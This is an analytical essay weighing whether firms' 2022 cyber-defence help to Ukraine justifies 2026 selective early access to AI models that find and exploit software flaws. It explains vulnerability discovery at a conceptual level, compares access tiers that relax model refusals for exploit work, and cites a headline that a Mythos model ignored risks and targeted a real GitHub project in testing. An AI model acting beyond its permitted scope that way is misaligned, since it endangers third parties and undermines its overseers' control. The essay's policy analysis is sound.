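# Wartime cyber protection as a precedent for early access to AI cyber capabilities

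## The help firms gave Ukraine and the argument from precedent

After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several large technology firms, most of them American, chose to help defend Ukrainian computer networks. They moved government data to servers abroad, screened incoming traffic, watched for malicious software and kept people online by satellite. In 2026 AI developers began letting selected companies and governments use their most capable models ahead of everyone else or under looser restrictions. These models can find flaws in software and can often work out how to exploit them. The question is how far the help given to Ukraine justifies this selective access.

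In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, machines under hostile control send a website, such as that of a ministry in Kyiv, so many requests at once that it cannot answer real visitors. A firm can keep the site up by routing requests through its own servers and dropping the hostile ones. Google expanded Project Shield, its free protection against DDoS attacks, to help Ukrainian networks, according to *Ukraine one year on*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. An AI developer could help the same ministry by giving its staff access to a model, which they could use to find flaws in the website's software, such as a page that mishandles certain input, and to draft repairs. OpenAI announced an offer to Ukraine along these lines on 23 September 2026.

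### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose the ministry's site lets residents upload photographs of war damage to claim compensation. The program that receives the files sets aside memory for a file name of 255 characters, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. A longer name spills into neighbouring memory, where the program records which instructions to run next. This is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. Vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for a long time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that Anthropic, a US AI developer, says one of its models found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

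Somebody eventually notices that a very long file name crashes the program. The crash is a nuisance, but to break in, the finder has to work out exactly which characters to put in the overflowing part so that the program runs the finder's commands instead of crashing. A script that does this reliably is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to break into or disrupt a system.

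The flaw is a zero-day until the software's maker fixes it, whether or not the maker knows about it. The name means that the maker has had zero days to deal with it. The finder can report the flaw so that the maker can write a patch, a change to the software that removes it. In this case, the patch would need only a line or two of code to refuse any name longer than 255 characters. The finder can also keep the flaw secret and use it to break in later. Governments face the same choice. In *Private-Sector Cyber Defense in Armed Conflict*, Pell (2022) recalls that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had openly criticised the US government for too often keeping zero-days for its own operations, because a firm cannot patch a flaw it does not know about.

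Even after the patch comes out, the ministry's server has the old flaw until the ministry installs the update, although the flaw is no longer a zero-day. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one, see where the length check was added, and build an exploit to use against owners who are slow to update. It therefore helps to know which machines are behind, and Pell lists among Microsoft's wartime measures a tool that maps devices still "unpatched against known vulnerabilities".

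The repairer and the intruder both need to know that long names cause an overflow. A filter against floods of traffic would not have fixed that flaw.

### Protective services and early access

A protective service is one that a firm (the provider) runs itself to keep the networks, data or connections of a state or organisation (the recipient) working under attack. The Ukrainian cases start in February 2022, when Microsoft discovered Foxblade, a program built to wipe data from computers in ministries and financial institutions, hours before the first Russian tanks crossed the border. Microsoft quickly updated its virus detection to block it. Much of the help firms gave Ukraine built on what they already ran for other customers, and it has lasted. In March 2026, *Ukraines Cyber Defence Evolution*, a brief from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, still listed integration with multinational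 technology companies as one of the four pillars of Ukraine's cyber resilience.

Early access means that a developer lets chosen parties use an AI model's cyber capabilities before general release, or with fewer restrictions than general release would carry. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of its Mythos model to a group of large firms and roughly 40 other organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, and said it had no plan to make the preview generally available. OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reports that in the same month the European Commission welcomed OpenAI's decision to give European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model at the time that was restricted to vetted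 defenders, while Mythos stayed closed to most governments.

Defenders are only one of the groups that want early access to a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes them from governments that want to inspect a model before release and from independent evaluators who test its safety. The comparison with Ukraine concerns defenders, including governments when they defend their own systems.

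### The argument in steps

Set side by side, the two practices suggest an argument from precedent. It is a reconstruction, put together from pieces that different writers supply separately:

1. In 2022 firms chose to aid a state under attack, and their choice met with wide acceptance.
2. Giving a chosen state early access to AI cyber capabilities is help of the same kind.
3. So AI developers have the same freedom to choose whom they help, and the same presumption in favour of helping applies.

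Under a presumption in favour of early access, a critic would have to say what is wrong with a developer's decision to open its model to Ukraine, and the developer would not have to prove the decision wise. The argument assumes that like cases deserve like treatment, so it depends mostly on its second step. If early access lacks some feature of protective services that made people comfortable with the help of 2022, the conclusion does not follow, though it might still be true for other reasons. Without the precedent, a developer would have to defend each grant of access on its merits, and some would be easy to defend.

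The first step of the argument is mostly sound as history. ECFR says technology companies helped defend Ukraine "voluntarily and largely at their own cost", though it concedes in the same commentary that nobody has settled how much of the bill for Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, the company itself paid. In *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense*, Beecroft (2022) found that international support had increased Ukraine's capabilities. In a passage that Pell quotes, he calls the early decisions of company leaders "pivotal" and argues that companies had to be involved because only the firms that owned and operated the most widely used digital services could defend them at scale.

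The firms that chose to help Ukraine in 2022, however, had its active consent and the cooperation of their home government. When Microsoft found Foxblade, it called Anne Neuberger, a US deputy national security adviser, who helped it share the code with other countries. Days before the invasion, Kyiv amended its data protection law so that authorities could put their data in a public cloud. It later took special legal measures so that Microsoft could remotely switch off a risky software feature on Ukrainian machines. Smith himself stressed that Microsoft is "a company and not a government or a country". A developer that cites this precedent therefore needs the same consent and cooperation.

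Published sources widely accept the role of private firms in Ukraine's cyber defence. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls the private sector a crucial line of defence in Ukraine, more so than in any earlier conflict. In *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine*, Aspen Digital expects a growing need for Western companies to lead such efforts around the world. Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation, Georgii Dubynskyi, has called the collaboration with firms critical.

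Some of this testimony comes from people involved in the events. Beecroft interviewed company representatives and a Ukrainian official, and he warned that the success might not last and that nobody had a full picture of Russian operations. When Pell wrote, Microsoft's own reports were the most complete public inventory of Russian cyber operations in the war. A reporter for the news site Cyberscoop interviewed a dozen experts, who all criticised Microsoft's June 2022 report for lacking the evidence to support its claims. Some of the goodwill therefore rests on accounts that outsiders could not check, though this does not show that the help failed.

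A more serious difficulty is that people can accept the help without accepting the firms' power to decide on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another US think tank, describes the technology sector as a "quasi-ally to Kyiv" but warns that dependence on Starlink exposed the fragility of outsourcing national security to companies. Its example is Musk, who declined to maintain satellite service for a Ukrainian drone mission. The University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* quotes Tobias Liebetrau, who objects that chief executives with access to critical infrastructure can make geostrategic decisions without government control. He also doubts that it is wise to rely on Microsoft to define the threat. The record of 2022 therefore gives decent support to a presumption in favour of helping, but much weaker support to firms' freedom to choose, since that includes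 the freedom to refuse or to stop.

On the second step, OpenAI's representatives come closest to drawing the parallel. Stan (2026), in *Ukraine is already on the front line*, quotes Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, who said that Ukraine's defenders "need support now". George Osborne, who runs its programme for governments, spoke of protecting civilian infrastructure against both physical and digital attack. Both used the language of aid to a country at war, but they represent an interested party and assumed the parallel without arguing for it. OpenAI's general case also does not depend on a war. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services in the United States and around the world. A water utility in peacetime may well deserve such help, but the help firms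 gave Ukraine in 2022 is little evidence either way.

RUSI instead traces early access to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages while its policy director was warning that the technology could be used for disinformation. If that is the precedent, a developer that grants early access is partly lifting a restriction it imposed because the model is dangerous, whereas Google in 2022 extended a protection it already offered for free. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* explains that caution is needed because a model that finds thousands of software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders. Nolan reports that Anthropic has acknowledged much the same about its own model.

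The third step has already met resistance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, so the US government plainly does not regard the choice of recipients as the developer's alone. RUSI is uneasy about both sides of that dispute. It finds that developers set the terms of access case by case, and it asks who draws up the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those denied access.

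### What "the same kind" depends on

Whether the second step holds depends on four properties of the help.

The first difference is what the provider hands over. The ministry behind the filter gets a website that stays up, while the ministry with the model gets answers, which might include where in the code long file names cause an overflow, a working exploit that proves the flaw is real, or a finished patch. Help can be a result, a piece of knowledge, or a lasting ability to produce more knowledge, and two offers with the same purpose can differ in which of these they provide.

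Revocation means that a provider ends a recipient's use of a service or model. People accept a firm's discretion more readily if the firm can correct a mistake by ending access. It therefore matters which protections lapse after revocation, which patches stay installed, and what happens to any exploits that were saved.

Recipients may also be able to repurpose defensive help for attack. If the ministry bought its upload program from a vendor, every other customer of that vendor has the same overflow, and some of those customers may be in Russia, where the ministry could use the overflow against them. Protective services raise the same question, as the dispute over Starlink and drones shows. The comparison has to establish how much of each kind of help a recipient can use to attack, and how much extra work that takes.

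Finally, someone outside the agreement might copy the help. The case for aiding Ukraine assumes that Ukraine receives the aid, but a stranger could get hold of an account, and written answers can spread beyond the person who asked for them. So it matters what a third party could obtain and whether the provider would notice.

An offer can resemble the help of 2022 in one of these respects and differ in another, and the details of the arrangement matter as much as the technology. A developer could come close to providing a protective service by keeping the model in its own building, having its own staff examine the ministry's software, and sending over only patches. It could instead give the ministry's staff accounts with most of the model's refusals switched off and let them use the model without supervision.

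## How protective services shielded Ukraine's networks

### Filtering a flood of traffic

A ministry puts a filter in front of its website by changing one public record, which links the site's name to the numerical address of its server. Browsers look up this record before they connect, so once the ministry replaces its own address with the filtering provider's, visitors reach the provider's machines first. Cloudflare, a US company that protects websites this way, runs a content delivery network, which CircleID's *Why over compliance with sanctions at the internet infrastructure level* (2022) describes as a worldwide system of servers that delivers content from those closest to the user.

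Suppose the ministry's server has a link that carries 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), and genuine visitors use 0.2 Gbit/s of it. Attackers start sending 100 Gbit/s. Only about 1 per cent of the total fits through the link, and the network equipment in front of it discards the rest without checking who sent it. If the losses are random, about 0.002 Gbit/s of genuine traffic gets through, and residents see a page that never finishes loading. Better software on the ministry's server would not help, because most of the genuine traffic is discarded before it reaches the server.

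With the filter in place, the 100 Gbit/s arrives at the provider's network instead. If the attacking machines are scattered around the world and the provider has 100 locations, each location has to absorb about 1 Gbit/s. The provider discards kinds of traffic that no website needs, limits how many requests one address may send, and tests suspicious browsers before letting them through. Genuine visitors use 0.2 Gbit/s of the ministry's link, which leaves 0.8 Gbit/s to spare, so the filter must stop at least 99.2 per cent of this attack. If it stops 99.9 per cent, it passes on 0.1 Gbit/s of hostile traffic, and the link easily carries the total of 0.3 Gbit/s. At 99 per cent, it would pass on 1 Gbit/s of hostile traffic, enough to fill the link by itself.

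The provider holds most of the controls. It writes the rules that separate hostile requests from genuine ones, and its machines normally have to decrypt requests to an encrypted site to inspect them, so the ministry must trust it with their contents. In a war zone, the ministry must also trust the provider to keep its data centres secure. Prince, who runs Cloudflare, writes in *Steps we've taken around Cloudflare's services in Ukraine, Belarus, and Russia* that the company moved customers' encryption keys out of its data centres in all three countries and set its servers there to disable themselves if they lost power or connection. The ministry can adjust its settings, and it can always point its domain name back at its own server and give up the provider's protection.

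The service keeps the ministry's website working and may also give it a list of the addresses that attacked it, many of which will belong to strangers' hijacked machines. The ministry can't use the service to attack anyone, because the filter only discards traffic on its way to the ministry. Cloudflare also protected Russian organisations. In March 2022, Ukrainian officials and activists complained that this protection was blocking cyberattacks meant as protests against the invasion, according to BloombergQuint's *Cloudflare Rebuffs Ukraine Requests to Stop Working With Russia*. Cloudflare dropped customers with ties to sanctioned parties but refused to leave Russia altogether. Prince argued that leaving would cut ordinary Russians off from outside news and expose government critics who relied on Cloudflare's protection.

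### Moving a government's data abroad

Until a week before the invasion, the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers inside its own buildings, where missiles and artillery could reach them. On 17 February, parliament changed the law so that ministries could give copies of their records to cloud hosting firms, which rent out storage and computing power in large data centres abroad. Officials first had to decide which records the state could not do without. *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reported that Liam Maxwell of Amazon met Ukraine's ambassador in London on the day of the invasion, and that they wrote a list with pen and paper. The list included the population register, land ownership, tax payments, bank records and education registries.

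Amazon then flew rugged storage units called Snowballs from Dublin to Kraków, and Ukrainians took them over the border. Staff copied the data onto the units and sent much of it on to the cloud over secure networks. Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* repeats Amazon's count of more than 10 petabytes transferred from 27 ministries, 18 universities, dozens of companies and others. The 1 Gbit/s link in the example would need about two and a half years to carry that much. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) describes a parallel effort in which the company and more than 90 Ukrainian digital officers moved many of the central government's most important operations to the cloud within ten weeks. That effort eventually reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned enterprises.

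A ministry can store a copy of a register in the cloud and rebuild from it after a fire, or it can run the register there, so that officials and residents can keep using it even if the ministry's building burns down. Running it there requires a working internet connection into Ukraine. In both cases the provider owns, guards and powers the machines, while the ministry decides which programs run on them and who may log in. Ministries therefore control much more of a cloud service than of a traffic filter.

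Schroeder and Dack's *A Parallel Terrain* (2023) reports that Russian missiles partially destroyed the government's main data centre in Kyiv soon after the invasion. Microsoft's transfers to the cloud ran over ten weeks, so the early strike does not show how much data they had saved by then. In Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022), Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, credits the migration with saving the government and the economy, and says that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". He was speaking in Las Vegas during an Amazon conference that marked a memorandum on the company's continued support for Ukraine.

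### Watching computers for malware

For the third service, the recipient lets a protection program run on each computer and report activity there to the provider, which compares these reports with those from its other customers. Microsoft says it receives 24 trillion signals a day from devices and cloud services around the world, so an odd program on a machine in Lviv may match something its analysts have seen elsewhere. When they identify a new piece of malware, they write a signature, a description that lets the protection program recognise the file, and send it to every computer running the program so that the file is blocked wherever it next appears.

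Speed matters because a wiper can spread through an organisation's network and destroy the data on thousands of machines. Microsoft says its threat intelligence unit repeatedly produced new signatures within a few hours. In March 2022, a Russian military unit aimed a wiper at a shipping company in Lviv. Machine-learning models that combined signals from the company's network and the cloud blocked it the first time they encountered it, without a new signature or human intervention. This worked only because the company had connected its protection program to Microsoft's cloud.

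The provider can also change a computer's settings remotely. Under the special legal measures described earlier, Microsoft switched on a setting called controlled folder access across Ukraine. It allows only trusted programs to alter files in protected folders, which makes it harder for a wiper on the machine to overwrite them. Normally an organisation's own administrators would have had to turn it on device by device, which was dangerous work in a country under bombardment.

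Countering some threats takes people as well as software. Kaushik describes in *Ukraine's cyber defence* how ESET, a Bratislava security company, identified malware aimed at a high-voltage substation and worked with Ukraine's computer emergency response team to deal with it. The malware, Industroyer2, was a new version of a program that had cut power to thousands of people in 2016.

Monitoring produces a blocked file, an alert or a safer setting. A signature helps a computer recognise a wiper but does not contain a working copy of it. Firms also shared intelligence about Russian methods with Ukrainian agencies, and anyone who has learned it keeps that knowledge.

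### Internet by satellite

Starlink gave towns another way online when their cables and phone masts had been hit, which neither a filter nor a register in Frankfurt could do. The recipient places a terminal no larger than a backpack under open sky and connects it to power. The terminal exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit, which relay them to a ground station connected to the internet. Schroeder and Dack explain that low orbits allow a relatively strong signal, and they found little reporting of successful Russian jamming. The ground stations are on NATO territory, so Russia could not attack them without widening the war.

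Ukrainian users own or borrow their Starlink terminals, but SpaceX, Musk's company, runs the satellites and decides where and for whom the service works. The terminals provide an ordinary internet connection that isn't restricted by purpose, so a hospital, a tax office and an artillery battery can all use it.

### Speed and existing relationships

Help arrived quickly in 2022. *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025), an Atlantic Council study of why firms got involved, recounts that Fedorov asked Musk for Starlink in a tweet on 26 February. Musk replied within twelve hours that the service was active, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Amazon had its storage units in Kraków by Saturday, two days after the invasion began.

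Both firms already had ties to Ukraine, however. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had been working with Ukraine for weeks, was waiting for official approval, and took the tweet as permission. In *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*, Amazon credits its quick start partly to earlier work with Ukrainian organisations on their cyber defences. Fedorov had also toured Silicon Valley six months before the invasion. Firms without such ties often could not find out whom to call, according to Schroeder, who interviewed executives and held workshops with companies and governments. Fedorov sent more than 4,000 requests to companies, governments and other organisations in the first month. Ukrainian offices sometimes asked several firms for the same thing, so some firms prepared help that nobody needed.

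A survey of Ukrainian organisations for the NATO CCDCOE's March 2026 brief supports this. Between August and October 2025, the centre gathered answers from 39 people in 21 organisations, including government agencies, military bodies, companies and civil society groups. Respondents said personal contacts, often over Signal or WhatsApp, were frequently more effective than official channels in an emergency. Such arrangements are quick to set up but can collapse when someone involved changes jobs.

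Almost every company representative whom Schroeder interviewed also stressed the moral clarity of the war. Taking sides was easier because it cost them little business. A Georgetown University research centre counted 18 US technology companies that had helped directly on the battlefield or kept infrastructure and government functions running, and none had significant economic ties to Russia. A firm that earned much of its revenue from the attacker would have faced a harder choice, and Ukraine offers little evidence about what such a firm would do.

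### Scale, cost and dependence

Beecroft sorted the help into six kinds of activity. His examples of defenders sent to Ukraine or its neighbours come only from governments, while his examples of cloud migration come only from companies. Remote defence involved both, and Britain found a practical way to combine them. Ukrainian agencies choose the tasks, commercial security firms carry them out, and the Foreign Office pays and coordinates. Beecroft also found that years of training and legal reform before the war had been worthwhile but could not replace a rapid surge of outside capability. Ukraine had followed much of the best advice, but its government data was still concentrated on vulnerable local servers when the invasion began.

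Supporting Ukraine was expensive. By June 2022, Microsoft valued its total support at $239 million, including $107 million for the move to the cloud, though its actual costs may have been different. In September 2022, SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding Starlink in Ukraine and asked for more than $120 million for the rest of the year. It estimated that the next twelve months could cost close to $400 million. Schroeder and Dack note that, by SpaceX's own account, outside funders such as the US, British and Polish governments had at least partly paid for most of the roughly 20,000 terminals. Musk soon withdrew the threat to stop funding the service, but other firms told Schroeder that they could not support Ukraine forever without government money.

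By 2025, more than 85 per cent of the 21 organisations in the NATO CCDCOE survey, or at least 18, relied heavily on US technology providers. Technical experts said that changing providers would mean rebuilding whole systems, because people had made the original choices in an emergency and built everything else on top of them. In 2024, the government adopted rules to keep state systems from getting locked in to particular providers. Several organisations also worried that the state might be unable to afford the commercial contracts that would replace subsidised help.

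Most respondents still thought the trade-off was worth it. One government decision-maker said that the risk of losing data to the fighting far outweighed the risk of storing it abroad. That seems right for 2022, when the alternative was to keep the data on servers within range of Russian missiles. A government that accepts the same dependence in peacetime gets much less in return, and it has time to negotiate better terms.

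### How much the firms changed

Showing that a service worked is much easier than showing that it changed the war. A provider can measure how much hostile traffic reached its network and how much it passed on, and count the files it blocked. Those measurements provide little evidence of whether Russia would have crippled the Ukrainian state without these services.

Many people close to the events think the help mattered a great deal. Six months into the war, the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said the world had "arguably seen the most effective defensive cyber activity in history". Ukrainian officials called international assistance vital, and an overwhelming majority of NATO CCDCOE's respondents said international partnerships had significantly improved Ukraine's cyber defences. But the witnesses are not a balanced group. Of the ten people Beecroft thanks for interviews,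 eight worked for companies that took part and one for the British government. The tenth, Oleksandr Potii of Ukraine's communications security service, is the source he cites for the Ukrainian officials' view. CCDCOE heard from far more Ukrainians, but it withheld their identities for security reasons and warns that its small sample may not reflect the whole sector. Neither study could measure what would have happened without the firms.

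Dozens of company representatives told Schroeder that they struggled to tell whether their help was effective once they had delivered it. Microsoft has conceded that it cannot evaluate the broader strategic impact of Russia's cyber operations. Without knowing that impact, nobody can calculate how much strategic damage the defenders prevented.

Ukraine's own preparation is one rival explanation. Russian hackers had been attacking the country for years, and its defenders had learned from the attacks. Schroeder reports that officials estimated the share of pirated or unsupported software on Ukrainian networks fell from more than 80 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2020. Because software makers do not send patches to users of pirated copies, that change alone would have closed many security holes before any firm offered free help. Kaushik, drawing on a closed discussion among industry experts,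 officials and researchers, likewise concludes that private contributions built on a long Ukrainian effort.

Russia's shortcomings are another explanation for why Ukraine's networks held up. Analysts have pointed to poor coordination between its cyber units and its army, rivalry among its agencies and a lack of preparation. Some think Russia spared certain networks because it wanted to spy on them. Beecroft found that after a few carefully planned operations around the invasion, Russia fell back on floods of traffic and deceptive emails, perhaps because complex attacks take many months to prepare and missiles were quicker. Traffic filters handle such floods better than they handle other attacks.

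Microsoft reported that it detected no Russian intrusions in Estonia, which had adopted cloud services, while Latvia and Lithuania together made up 14 per cent of the intrusions it saw outside Ukraine. This is weak evidence that cloud services protected Estonia, because the three countries differ in many other ways and Microsoft sells cloud services. The available evidence shows at most that the firms added capacity Ukraine could not have built in time, and that this capacity stopped some particular attacks. It is unclear how much this capacity contributed to Russia's failure in cyberspace.

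### How defensive the services were

All four services protect against attack, but some of what they protect is military. Microsoft says that moving to the cloud let Ukraine's government sustain its "civil and military operations". A cloud provider that hosts a defence ministry's ammunition records is helping to supply its forces with ammunition. Starlink supported combat more directly. President Zelenskyy used it for his speeches, but soldiers also used it to coordinate artillery strikes and direct drones. Schroeder and Dack quote one soldier as saying that without it "our army would collapse into chaos".

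Schroeder divides technical aid into humanitarian help, protection of critical infrastructure, support for government and military application, and stresses that these overlap in practice. The four services fall at different points in this range. A filter in front of a compensation website is almost purely defensive. Monitoring can protect an army's computers as well as a hospital's, but it affects only the computers it protects. Cloud hosting and satellite links provide general-purpose computing and communication, both of which an army needs in order to attack. The help of 2022 therefore cannot be justified on the grounds that it could only serve defence, but none of the four services gave Ukraine a new way to break into somebody else's computer.

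Microsoft's map of unpatched devices was the closest this help came to information about vulnerabilities. It covered only Ukraine's own machines and flaws that the software's makers already knew about. A Ukrainian official who wanted to break into a server in Moscow would not have learned from it about any new flaws, or whether that server had the known ones.

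## What early access to AI vulnerability discovery hands over

Unlike Microsoft's map, an AI model with strong cyber capabilities can find flaws that have no patch because nobody knew about them. What a recipient gets from such a model depends on which steps of finding and repairing a flaw the recipient is allowed to use it for.

### From code to patch

The ministry could start by giving the model the source code of its photo-upload program. If it bought the program without the source code, it could supply the finished program or a test copy of the running website. The model then lists possible flaws, including the unchecked file name. Some won't be real, so a person or another run of the model has to confirm each one, in this case by making the test copy crash.

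Next, somebody has to show how serious the flaw is. The repair can wait until Monday if a long file name can only crash the site, but not if it lets a stranger run commands on the server. A working exploit shows which is the case. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates used to verify a bank's website. In the ministry's case, a programmer would then write the patch and check that residents can still upload photographs, and the ministry would install the patch on every server that runs the program.

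OpenAI's *Daybreak* divides the work into "inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate, and prove". Inventory and assignment are easy to forget, but the ministry has to know which programs it runs and decide who will repair each one.

The ministry and an intruder do the same work up to and including building a working exploit. The ministry then repairs its own program, while the intruder runs the exploit against someone else's. This overlap is much older than AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that defenders have long attacked their own systems, in exercises called penetration tests, to predict what a real intruder would do.

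The ministry needs fewer steps than the intruder, however, because its programmer can add the length check as soon as somebody confirms the crash, without an exploit. An AI developer could therefore stop its model from building exploits and still let defenders repair many flaws. Defenders would lose some help deciding what to fix first, because a team with 400 reported flaws and time to fix 40 wants to know which ones an intruder could use.

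### Project Glasswing

The roughly 50 partners that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Participants could search their own systems and open-source software for vulnerabilities and run penetration tests. The recipients included Amazon and Microsoft, which had moved Ukrainian data abroad in 2022.

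This choice of recipients spreads the benefit further than a traffic filter could. If Microsoft uses the model to repair Windows, a ministry in Kyiv gets the patch with its next update, without needing access to the model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The suspension the US government ordered that month covered the next model, Mythos 5, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored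 risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026).

By 22 May the partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which filtered traffic for Ukrainian websites during the war, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

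Outsiders can't check most of this. The partners counted their own findings, and Anthropic published the total. The details stayed secret because the industry normally waits 90 days before disclosing a flaw, to give users time to update. The evidence from Mozilla is better because Mozilla fixed what it found. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find two versions before.

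That search did not find every flaw in Firefox. In November, OpenAI's researchers used a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find another 81 that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A recipient that searches its software once and fixes everything it finds may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who gets a stronger model six months later.

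### Finding outruns fixing

Anthropic concluded in May that progress in software security is now limited by how quickly people can verify flaws, disclose them to the software's maintainers, and patch them, and no longer by how quickly flaws can be found. Its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, separate from the partners' work, shows where the delay arises.

The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in these projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had checked, and the maintainers had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the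 company to slow down.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Much of the 90-day period remained, maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and they already had too much work. The first reason explained much less by November, when Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the count of proposed flaws had risen to 37,966. Reviewers had validated 5,276 as real and distinct, and maintainers had publicly fixed 217.

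That is about 0.6 per cent of the proposed flaws, but most of those had never been reviewed. The share of validated flaws is about 4 per cent, which is a fairer measure for Anthropic but still very low. Garrity also questioned the company's claim that 94.2 per cent of its findings are true, because its register contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. One project's results can't disprove an average, but the reports still took time to check.

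Vulnerabilities are fixed faster when whoever receives the finding also controls the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used one of the company's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

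If the ministry's own programmers wrote the upload program, they can repair it the same afternoon. If a vendor wrote it, the ministry can report the flaw and perhaps block long file names in the meantime, but it must wait for the vendor's patch. Until then, it holds a zero-day in a program that other people use. A model that finds flaws faster than vendors repair them will leave the ministry with more such zero-days.

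### Access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2026 OpenAI named the first organisations in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) gives the programme's premise as making advanced capabilities broadly available to defenders, while access grows with trust, validation and safeguards. The programme now operates under the Daybreak name, and in August OpenAI gave it two access tiers, Blue and Red. An access tier determines which models a vetted user gets and how far the developer relaxes the safeguards (the refusals, filters and account rules that limit what a model will do).

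When a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, for an exploit, OpenAI's systems normally screen the request, and the model is trained to refuse some requests that get through. Blue removed the screening but kept the refusal training. Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to get better at certain tasks, such as finding zero-days and combining several flaws into one exploit.

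OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login check. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary access and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0 per cent. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the test counts how often a model responds, not how often it succeeds. It also leaves out most of what Blue is for, such as searching for flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. In one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI thinks lost points for shorter and less detailed reports. Much of what Red added was fewer refusals to help with attacks, though it also added more skill at some of the tasks.

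Blue no longer covers all of OpenAI's newest models. By late November 2026, according to OpenAI, it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models kept their standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, requires separate approval in addition to Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating of High.

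Anthropic reorganised its access programmes on 6 October. Until then, it had run Glasswing for Mythos and a separate Cyber Verification Program, which reduced safeguards on its other models for vetted users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. Glasswing members are moving to the most permissive tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms, compared below with OpenAI's as of early December.

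| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting and confirming flaws, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, building and testing exploits | Organisations |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Sorting and confirming flaws, malware analysis, responding to incidents | Organisations and individuals |
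| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, building exploits and other attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users |

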